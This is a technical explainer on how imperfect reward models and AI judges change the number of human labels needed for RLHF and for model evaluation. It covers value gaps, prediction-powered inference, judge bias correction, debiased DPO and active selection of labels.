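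Their simplest method for finding such a policy trains two copies of a learner against each other. After every run, a person chooses between the two results, and that choice serves as the reward. Because the method doesn't learn a reward function, it needs a new label for every run, so the number of labels once again grows with the amount of reinforcement learning.

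## How a better reward model changes the number of labels

Few projects start without a reward model. Developers can download one, reuse one from an earlier system or another language, or ask a capable language model to score responses. None of these measures the true reward exactly, but each may reduce the number of human labels a project needs. The size of the reduction depends on the reward model's quality, which is hard to define.

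### The value gap and pairwise accuracy

The value gap Δ, as calculated so far, compares average true rewards. Huang and colleagues, who study what imperfect reward models are worth, also count the KL penalty. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. If π* is the best policy for the true reward and π_r is the best policy for the reward model r, then

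Δ = J(π*) − J(π_r)

This difference equals β · KL( π_r ‖ π* ) by the derivation of the best policy, so Δ is zero only when the reward model leads to exactly the best policy. In the four-answer example, the reward model that gives the worthless answer D a score of 8 lowers the true reward by 0.62. Its Δ is larger, at 3.78, because the trained policy also incurs a large penalty for moving so far towards D.

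Pairwise accuracy can lead to a very different conclusion. The table compares that reward model with two others at β = 1. The middle column shows the share of pairs from the reference policy that each model puts in the wrong order.

| Reward model's mistake | Pairs in the wrong order | Value gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores D 8 instead of 0 | 0.08% | 3.78 |
| Scores D 2.1 instead of 0 | 0.08% | 0.005 |
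| Scores A 0.55 and B 0.45, instead of 0 and 1 | 36% | 0.10 |

The top two reward models rank all four answers identically, so no accuracy test could tell them apart, but one gap is about 800 times the other. The third model gets more than a third of pairs wrong and is still far safer to train against than the first. This is because the best policy depends exponentially on the size of an error, which accuracy doesn't measure.

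### Benchmarks as predictors of the trained policy

Nobody can compute Δ without the true reward, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They then checked whether the scores predicted how useful a reward model was.

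Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark generally did better at best-of-n sampling. Each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and the correlation between benchmark score and resulting performance was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Benchmark scores were less predictive for reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

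Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different language model than the policy or learned from different prompts. This fits a theorem by Razin and colleagues that the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another, because it can give clearly different scores to the first policy's common responses but nearly equal scores to the second's.

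The amount of optimization may explain part of the contrast. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as common as it was. For a reward range of 1 and the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the formula for the best policy allows a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Rare reward model errors therefore matter much more with PPO. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from their runs, which would hide any overoptimization that came later.

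Other studies found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies after training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

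In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's score on a chat benchmark mainly by making its answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much steadier, and the policy also did about 3% better on a mathematics competition. The researchers concluded that a reward model's weaknesses, such as how easily a policy can exploit it, matter more than its benchmark score.

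Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, with ArmoRM again standing in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and was negative for some of the language models, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts.

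Part of the reason is that some errors speed up training. Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and bad ones with −1, and that the policy gives them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of the theory, training raises each answer's probability at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the answer's reward and the average. That rate is 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one, so the policy first learns to give mostly the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy would move directly to the excellent one.

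Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the excellent answer gets rarer. The proof covers a single prompt with exact gradients and no KL penalty, but they saw a similar effect in a real model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while an all-or-nothing reward taught it both. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-credit reward worked.

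A better accuracy measure, based on the theory, does not count a misordered pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make such a response more common. It usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but still weakly.

A related limitation of the value gap is that it describes the best policy for a reward model, and a real training run may stop well before reaching that policy. The gap is still the right measure for asking how many labels a reward model can save, because it quantifies what is left to learn.

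### Why a good policy also covers the best one

Since benchmarks are unreliable, Huang and colleagues assume that a project has W reward models and no information about their quality. The project has to use human labels both to identify the best reward model and to learn how to improve on it.

Their starting point is coverage, which decides how much the labels on a policy's responses reveal about the best policy. They measure it by averaging, over the best policy's responses, each response's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the policy being tested. (This is the square of the coefficient C in the bound by Tang and colleagues.) A value of 1 means that the two policies are identical. Their central lemma is

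coverage ≤ 1 + κ · ( J(π*) − J(π) ) / β

where κ is a constant of roughly e^(2R/β) and R is the reward range. A policy with a small value gap therefore can't miss much of what the best policy does.

The gap on the right equals β · KL( π ‖ π* ), so a small gap means a small divergence. But a small divergence doesn't by itself guarantee a small coverage coefficient. If the best policy gives some response 1% of the time and π never gives it, the divergence can be as low as 0.01 while the coverage coefficient is infinite. The KL penalty rules this case out, because any policy that is optimal for some reward between 0 and R gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(R/β) of the reference policy's. Two such policies therefore differ by at most a factor of e^(2R/β) on any response, and with this bound a small divergence does imply a small coverage coefficient.

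Without the KL penalty, the lemma fails. If one response has a reward of R and several others have slightly less, a policy that always gives one of the others is almost optimal, but labelling its responses never reveals the best one. The learner then has to choose between earning a good reward now and exploring. The KL penalty removes this choice, because the policies worth imitating also produce the responses worth labelling.

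For the third reward model in the table above, the lemma gives an upper bound of 6.6 on the coverage coefficient, and the actual value is 1.2. The bound loosens quickly as β shrinks. With the same reward range of 2 and β = 0.1, κ is about 10^17, so the bound is useful only when the gap is almost zero.

### Borrowing from imperfect reward models

The algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization, collects one label per round. A policy produces one response to a new prompt, the reference policy produces another, and a person picks the better one. What varies is the policy that produces the first response:

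1. In a fixed share α of rounds, an ordinary online learning algorithm chooses the policy, ignoring the existing reward models.
2. In the other rounds, the algorithm picks from W + 1 candidates. W of them are the best policies for the existing reward models. The last is a policy trained on all the labels collected so far.
3. It estimates each candidate's value from the labels and uses the highest. Policies from the existing reward models get a bonus that shrinks as people judge more of their responses, so the algorithm tries each one before giving up on it. The policy trained on the labels gets a cautious estimate, so it takes over only when the evidence for it is good.
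4. At the end, the algorithm trains a final policy on all the labels.

Here, the existing reward models only influence which responses people see and don't supply any labels. Their errors can therefore waste some labels but don't enter the final policy as false data. The policy trained on the labels matters because its value gap keeps shrinking, while the value gaps of the existing reward models are fixed.

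### The two stages of the bound

Huang and colleagues measure progress by adding up the shortfall in J over all rounds. For ordinary online methods, the total after t labels grows like √(P·t), where P is the complexity of the policy class. The average shortfall is then √(P/t), so reducing it to ε takes about P/ε² labels, the same inverse-square law as before.

With W existing reward models, the part of the total that comes from borrowing grows at first like

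√(W·t) + Δ·t

where Δ is now the value gap of the best of them. The first term is the cost of finding out which reward model to trust, and the second is the cost of trusting it although it is imperfect. Until about W/Δ² labels, the first term is larger, so the number of reward models has replaced the complexity of the policy class. If P is 1,000 and W is 4, reaching a given shortfall above Δ takes 250 times fewer labels, at least on paper.

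As labels accumulate, the best reward model's fixed error becomes the main source of regret. The second stage starts at around W²/Δ² labels. From then on, the method relies mainly on the policy trained on the labels, and after enough rounds the total regret grows like √t, regardless of P and W. Huang and colleagues don't say how many rounds this takes in practice. Before then, the guarantee can be worse than that of ordinary online learning by a factor of 1/α.

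For four reward models, the switch comes at these points:

| Value gap of the best reward model | W²/Δ² with W = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

The calculation leaves out constants and logarithms, including factors that grow exponentially with the reward range, so these numbers can't forecast how many labels a project needs, and only their ratios are meaningful. Halving the gap quadruples the switching point, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies the switching point by a hundred.

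A better reward model saves labels early on because the project starts closer to the best policy, but each further improvement takes more labels. The developer has to measure the remaining errors before correcting them, and small errors take many labels to measure. If a better reward model cuts the starting gap to the best policy from 0.1 to 0.01, the developer needs almost no labels to reach 0.1, but needs a hundred times as many as before to beat the reward model. Whether the developer then buys more labels or fewer depends on how much the remaining improvement is worth.

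Later theory has improved on the √t rate. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a logarithmic rate without existing reward models. The proof uses the same fact that the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy within a fixed ratio of the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and it still depends on the complexity of the reward class. So existing reward models may be most valuable early on, when there are too few labels for the better rate to help.

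### When one of the reward models is right

If Δ = 0, one of the W reward models already leads to the best policy. The switching point W²/Δ² is then infinite, so the second stage never starts, and labels are used only to identify the right reward model. The regret from borrowing stops growing once that model is identified, and is at most about the sum of 1/Δ(w) over the wrong reward models, where Δ(w) is the gap of reward model w.

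Suppose three wrong reward models have gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Ruling out each one takes about 1/Δ(w)² labels, or 25, 100 and 400, again without constants. About three quarters of these labels are needed to rule out the reward model that is almost right. If there were only one reward model and its gap were zero, training would need no labels. But the developers would have to know that the gap was zero, and they can't learn that from the reward model itself.

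### A small test on summaries

Estimating the value of every candidate takes too much computation with a language model, so Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version based on win rates. This version uses an existing reward model as long as the responses that model picks tend to beat the current policy's other responses, and returns to ordinary training when they no longer do.

The policy was T5-small, a language model with under 100 million parameters, which learned to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B simulated the human labeller. The four imperfect sources of reward were two formulas, ROUGE and BERTScore, and two larger T5 models. The formulas measure how closely a summary resembles one written by a person, while the T5 models scored a summary by how likely they were to write it.

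Training ran for three rounds of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the chosen source picked the four summaries it rated highest from 32 of the policy's, and the policy added four more. The simulated labeller scored all eight, and the best and worst became a training pair for DPO. The table shows how often the resulting policy beat three alternatives.

| Round | Against training without transfer | Against using only ROUGE, the worst source | Against using only T5-large, the best source |
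|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

The advantage over training without transfer is real but small, with margins of error of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Using T5-large throughout did slightly better than the method in two rounds and slightly worse in the third. Developers wouldn't know in advance that T5-large was the best source, but the method identified it. By the third round, the method had mostly stopped using transfer, as the theory suggests. When the team replaced DPO with XPO, the online method used in their theory, the win rate over training without transfer was about 52% in every round.

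The experiment gives very little evidence of how many human labels a reward model can save. Both policies in each comparison trained on the same number of prompts, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many more the ordinary method would need to catch up. The simulated labeller never contradicted itself and scored 240,000 summaries in a single run, far more than one choice per prompt. ROUGE and BERTScore also need a human-written summary of every article, which a new project may not have. The results are averages of three runs with a very small model, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages from a large one.

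### When imperfect sources supply the labels

A cheaper option is to have the existing reward models compare responses instead of people. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) work out how much this can harm learning. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the same two responses. The sources may be people, reward models or simple rules, and each one's chance of preferring a response can differ from the ideal chance. Let ω be the largest total these differences can reach for any one source over all the rounds.

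They prove that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can keep the total shortfall below the larger of √(K/M) and ω in the worst case. Suppose K is 10,000 and every source is off by one percentage point each time, which makes ω 100. √(K/M) is 50 with four sources (M = 4) and 10 with a hundred, but the limit is 100 in both cases because ω is larger.

The paper's algorithm comes close to this limit by giving less weight to comparisons where imperfect labels could cause the most harm. An algorithm that treats every label as correct can do much worse. Its shortfall can reach ω·√K, up to a maximum of K. In the example, ω·√K and K are both 10,000, so an error of one percentage point per label could, in the worst case, stop the policy from learning anything.

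## Correcting AI labels with a few human labels

An error in AI labels does much less harm once someone has measured it. If an AI judge's approval rate is 8 percentage points too high, engineers can subtract 8 points from it. But measuring the error takes human labels, so this method saves work only when the error is easier to measure than the quantity the engineers want to know.

### Measuring the judge's error

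Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a general method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as astronomy and proteomics. PPI's confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions.

Suppose engineers want to know what share of a model's answers people would approve. An AI judge scores 10,000 answers as 1 or 0 and approves 80% of them. The judge and a group of people then both score another 200 answers. The judge approves 78% of these and the people approve 70%, so the judge is 8 points too generous and the corrected estimate is 72%. In general, with N answers that only the judge scores and n answers that people score too, the estimate is

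(average AI score on the N answers) + (average of human score − AI score on the n answers)

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as both sets of answers are random samples from the same source. A bad judge only makes it less precise. The precision depends mostly on how much the difference between the two scores varies from answer to answer. Suppose that, of the 200 answers in the example, the judge alone approves 24, the people alone approve 8, and they agree on the rest. The 200 human labels with the judge are then as informative as about 268 without it.

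With a worse judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. If the AI and human scores are equally spread out, the formula beats human labels alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with an adjustable weight λ:

(average human score on the n answers) + λ · (average AI score on the N answers − average AI score on the n answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 71.3% and makes the 200 human labels as precise as about 309 would be without the judge. With the best λ, the method is never less precise than human labels alone. But engineers have to estimate λ from the labels, which adds some noise when there are few labels.

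### What the correction saves

The sample efficiency factor is how many times more human labels would be needed for the same precision without the AI labels. In the example it is 309/200, or about 1.55. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for PPI with the best λ the factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human scores. They also prove that when both scores are either 0 or 1, no other unbiased method that uses the same random samples can do better.

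Reaching the limit would take an unlimited supply of AI labels. With N extra AI labels, the number of human labels n that matches the precision of M human labels alone satisfies

n = M · ( 1 − ρ² · N / (N + n) )

Suppose a human label costs $1.30 and an AI label costs $0.01, and engineers want the precision that 1,000 human labels would give. They buy an AI label for each answer that people label, plus 10,000 AI labels for other answers.

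| Correlation ρ | Limit on the factor | Human labels needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labels | 1 | 1,000 | $1,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 768 | $1,106 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 535 | $801 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 206 | $370 |

At a correlation of 1 there is no limit. At 0.3, the engineers would still need 918 human labels and would spend $1,302, so the judge would save them no money. Using a better judge helps much more than buying more AI labels from the same one. At a correlation of 0.7, even an infinite number of AI labels would only reduce the human labels needed from 535 to 510.

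### Judges no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues bound the correlation ρ for the case that matters most to developers, in which the newest model is at least as good as any available judge. The judge's agreement rate is the share of the model's answers on which its verdict is right. If this rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers the model gets right, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the sample efficiency factor is at most 2. For yes-or-no questions, the agreement rate equals the judge's own accuracy, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model can at best halve the number of human labels.

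Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. The judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, but an answer it rejects is as likely to be correct as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the factor is at most 1.8. If the model had made 10 mistakes and the judge had raised 10 false alarms, the limit would be 1.98, and it approaches 2 only as the model's error rate approaches zero.

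The saving is smaller still when the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose the model correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge does, and some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake and approves the answer. The factor is then at most 1.125. Ranking such models by uncorrected verdicts would also put them in the wrong order. A judge with 80% accuracy approves 95% of the answers from a model that is right 85% of the time, but only 85% of the answers from a model that is right 95% of the time. This is because the better model's extra correct answers are on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge rejects them.

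Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by grading one model's answers against another's. The best possible factor was below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 had judged the same pairs of answers from six chatbots, the factor came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. These models are old now, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model being judged. The paper also reviews earlier work that applied PPI to language models, where the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

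The theorem is about estimating a model's average score from answers chosen uniformly at random. It isn't about training, so it doesn't imply that RLHF with AI labels needs at least half the usual number of human labels. A policy can improve by learning from a biased judge, as long as the bias doesn't reverse the comparisons that matter. The limit does apply to checking how good the trained policy is.

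### Ways round the limit

The most promising way around the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, for some ε up to 1, it can reduce the human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. At best, a judge that makes half as many mistakes could cut the human labels to a quarter, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut them to a twentieth. The actual reduction can be smaller. If the model is wrong on 10% of answers and the judge wrongly rejects another 1%, the factor is about 10 rather than 20.

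Such judges are realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Developers also evaluate small, cheap models, which a stronger model can judge. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat. On MMLU, this raised the factor slightly above 2 for a model about five points less accurate than its judge, but the factor stayed below 2 for models close to the judge's level.

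The theorem also assumes that engineers pick answers for people to score without looking at the AI scores. They can instead sort the answers by AI score, divide them into groups, have people score the same fraction of each group, and use the average human score as the estimate. The AI scores then affect only which answers people score, as in the algorithm of Huang and colleagues.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three public datasets of human preferences, with ten groups for each category of comparison and human labels for a quarter of the items. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher. In a large pool of answers, reaching the same error without the groups would take 7% to 62% more human labels. The groups helped more on a task where people had checked whether a system's answers were supported by the evidence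 it cited. For one system, the error without the groups was almost three times as high. Judging is probably easier than answering on this task.

Once the answers were in ten groups, PPI could reduce the error only slightly further. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Grouping and correction use the same information, so their reductions in error can't simply be added together. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with grouping, because it needs no fitted weight. They also found that a smaller error in each system's score didn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

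### High agreement can mean nothing

Developers usually describe a judge by how often it agrees with people, but the number of human labels it saves depends on how well its verdicts correlate with theirs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and its approval rate equals the model's accuracy. Yet its verdicts save no human labels, because their correlation with the truth is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

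In this case, even a judge with no bias is useless, because nobody knows in advance that it is unbiased. Engineers have to confirm this with human labels, and that takes as many labels as measuring the model's score directly.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias either. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench. At that level of agreement, a judge's average could be 15 points too high or too low if all its errors were in the same direction. If it were too high for one model and too low for another, the ranking would be certain to be correct only if the models were more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points or less. To guarantee the right order from agreement alone, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time on every model.

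Low agreement can also be harmless. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right on only 60% of MMLU questions and picked a wrong answer at random on the rest. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not depend on which model was answering. A more informative measure than agreement is the average of the share of correct answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that approves answers at random scores 50% on this measure, the same as one that approves everything.

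### Human labels from the wrong responses

The correction can be badly wrong if the answers that people score differ from the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that every method tested, including a plain average of the human labels, is biased when the chance that a label is missing depends on what that label would have been. This could happen in RLHF if labellers tended to skip the answers they found worst.

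A correction for one model may also be wrong for another. The judge in the first example approved 94% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Suppose it now grades a model that is right only half the time. It will approve about 67% of the answers, and subtracting the old 8-point correction gives 59%, still 9 points too high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different formula, which comes from medical screening:

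(share of answers the judge approves − F) / (T − F)

where T is the share of correct answers that it approves and F is the share of wrong ones. For the weaker model this gives (0.67 − 0.40)/(0.94 − 0.40), or 50%, which is right. The formula works even if the human labels come from a set with a different share of correct answers, as long as T and F stay the same. But it is less precise than PPI. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before the formula can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, although one did qualify on AlpacaEval.

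T and F often change from one model to the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with one set of correction labels for both models, the formula estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge approved Qwen's correct answers 38 points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

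Each round of RLHF training in effect produces a new model, so a correction measured on earlier responses may be out of date, and checking it requires new human labels.

### Separating quality from the judge's bias

Could engineers avoid human labels by estimating the bias from the judge's own verdicts? AI judges often favour long or elaborate answers, so a natural idea is to add a term for elaboration to the Bradley-Terry model:

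P(judge prefers A to B) = σ( q(A) − q(B) + c · (x(A) − x(B)) )

Here q is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c is the size of the judge's bias. After fitting the model, engineers would drop the last term and rank the answers by q.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't determine c. If c falls by 1 and the quality of every elaborate answer rises by 1, every predicted probability stays the same. Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 units. The elaborate answer may be 2 units better and the judge fair, or the answers may be equally good and the judge biased by 2 units. Both explanations fit equally well, however many comparisons are collected.

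The same thing happened with real judges. In all 48 sets of comparisons that the team collected for this test, changing c made no difference to how well the model fitted, even after they multiplied the number of comparisons by 26. In practice, the software still returns a value of c because the statistical method adds an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to elaboration. When Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true, the correction recovered 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers for five of the cheaper judges and made little difference for most stronger ones. On a set of summaries where people really did prefer longer ones, it made the results worse. (Bias towards whichever answer comes first is different, because engineers can swap the order and see whether the verdict changes.)

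One remedy is to write a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and assume that both are equally good. A preference between them is then evidence of bias, and more comparisons make the estimate of c more certain. But the assumption is a claim about what people want, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, and a reader may find that the elaborate version really is better.

The other remedy is a small set of trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 or more trusted labels, this test never approved a correction when elaboration was a sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, it approved only 59% of the corrections when elaboration was irrelevant. Deciding whether a known bias needs correcting therefore takes far fewer labels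 than measuring a win rate precisely.

### Correcting the training loss

The same idea can be used in training. DPO adjusts a policy to reduce its average loss over labelled pairs, and an average loss can be corrected in the same way as an average score. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call the result debiased DPO. It uses N pairs that only an AI judge has compared and n pairs that people have compared as well. The policy π is trained to minimise

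(1/N) Σ ℓ(π; AI label) − (1/n) Σ w · [ ℓ(π; AI label) − ℓ(π; human label) ]

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair, the first sum is over the N pairs and the second is over the n pairs. If every weight w is 1, this is the PPI formula with a loss in place of a score.

When the person and the judge agree about a pair, the two losses in the bracket cancel. When they disagree, the bracket equals the policy's margin in favour of the person's choice, which is the reward difference that DPO computes from the policy's probabilities. Reducing the total loss therefore pushes the policy towards the person's choice on exactly those pairs. Ordinary DPO loss levels off as the margin grows, but this correction doesn't, so a very flexible policy could in principle keep lowering its loss by fitting a few disputed pairs ever more strongly. The result therefore depends on when training stops.

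The weights are used when the two sets of responses come from different sources, such as an old public dataset for the human labels and the current model for the AI labels. Each response's ratio is its probability under the source of the AI-labelled pairs divided by its probability under the source of the human-labelled pairs. The weight w of a pair is the product of its two ratios. If the current model is twice as likely as the old source to produce each response, the pair has a weight of 4. When these probabilities are unknown, Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and calculate the ratios from its output.

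Reweighting can't make up for responses that people rarely saw. In the earlier four-answer example, training raised the worthless answer D from 0.1% of responses to 58%. If the human labels came from the reference policy and the AI labels from the trained one, a comparison of D with A would get a weight of about 113, so the correction would depend on one or two people's choices. The paper's second method, which generates new responses during training, limits its weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. This keeps training stable but leaves most of a shift this large uncorrected.

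### How much the human labels matter

Xia and colleagues bound how far the average true reward falls short of that of the best policy. This is close to the value gap but leaves out the KL penalty. Under their more favourable conditions, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v·ν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights)

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and ν is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree. The constant in front grows as β shrinks and as coverage gets worse. Under weaker conditions, the first two terms are fourth roots instead of square roots.

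The number of human labels, n, appears only in the second term, as ν/n. A judge that disagrees with people half as often therefore needs half as many human labels for the same guarantee. If the judge always agreed with people, the second and third terms would vanish, and AI labels alone would be enough. If the rate of disagreement stays fixed, adding AI labels shrinks only the first term, so the number of human labels eventually limits the result. The proof assumes that both sets of labels use the same mix of prompts and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

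The team deliberately biased the judges used in the experiments. One favoured the response listed first, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text it was likely to write itself. By default, 20% of the labels came from a trusted source and the rest from the biased judge. A sentiment classifier supplied the trusted labels for the first task and the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two, so no people took part in the labelling. The table shows how often each policy's responses won, according to the trusted source.

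| Task | Biased judge's agreement with trusted labels | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The last column is a ceiling, since that policy had trusted labels for every pair. Mixing the two kinds of label doesn't remove the bias. Debiasing closed 55% of the gap to the ceiling on reviews, 29% on summaries and 35% on dialogue. A second language model, which had no part in the training, also preferred the debiased policies for summaries and dialogue, by about two points. Each figure has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points, so the dialogue result is uncertain. Each also comes from a single training run. Reweighting contributed little, since setting the estimated weights to 1 lowered the win rate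 on summaries by 0.6 points.

Xia and colleagues also varied the share of trusted labels for summaries, using 14,764 prompts in total. Debiased DPO won 73.4% of the time with 10% trusted labels, compared with 72.5% for ordinary DPO on mixed labels with 30%. The two were about equal when judged by the second language model. Debiasing therefore performed about as well as adding roughly 3,000 trusted labels to the mixed data. The experiments include no policy trained on the small trusted set alone, so they don't show how many trusted labels the biased AI labels replaced.

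## Choosing which responses people judge

Debiased DPO learns from whichever pairs people happened to judge. In active labelling, engineers choose pairs by how informative they expect the labels to be. A project that generates many responses for each label it requests can be selective about which ones people see.

### What one label can teach

Suppose four reward models fit the existing labels equally well but may make different predictions for new pairs of responses. The table gives each model's predicted chance that people prefer the first response.

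| Pair of responses | Four predictions | Average | Expected information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite answer and an insult | 97%, 97%, 97%, 97% | 97% | 0 bits |
| Two equally good answers | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A short answer and a detailed one | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |

A label on the insult can't distinguish between the four models, because they all make the same prediction. A label on the two equally good answers can't either, because every model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. But a single label on the short and detailed answers changes the odds between the two groups of models from even to 9 to 1. The last column measures this information in bits, and a choice between two options can supply at most 1 bit.

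Asking people about every pair with an average prediction near 50% would therefore waste many labels. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in people's choices and remains no matter how many labels are collected. If people are evenly split between short and detailed answers, enough labels will bring all four models' predictions to 50%, and the question will no longer be worth asking. The preference-to-reward interface used the same principle by collecting judgments only on responses where the candidate rewards disagreed.

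The spread of the models' reward scores is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. One model may score two responses 2 and 0 while another scores them 12 and 10, but the gap is the same, so both predict the same choice. Even when one model puts the gap at 5 and another at 8, both give the higher-scoring response a more than 99% chance of being chosen. Comparing the predicted choices avoids both problems.

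### Asking where a hundred predictions differ

Asghari and colleagues built this principle into a complete training system, which they published in March 2026. In earlier work, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had reached high performance with far fewer queries by using reward uncertainty to choose them, but only the reward model learned from the answers. The new system also trains the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. It repeats four steps:

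1. The policy generates sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 small networks predict the choice between the two responses in each of the 120 possible pairs. The system requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The reward model and the small networks train on the 64 new choices.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model.

The small networks sit on top of the reward model and add less than 5% to its parameters. Each one adds the output of a fixed part with random weights to the output of a part that learns from the labels. The random parts make the networks disagree at first. The learning parts can reduce this disagreement for responses like those already labelled, so remaining disagreement is a sign of missing data. Researchers call this kind of model an epistemic neural network.

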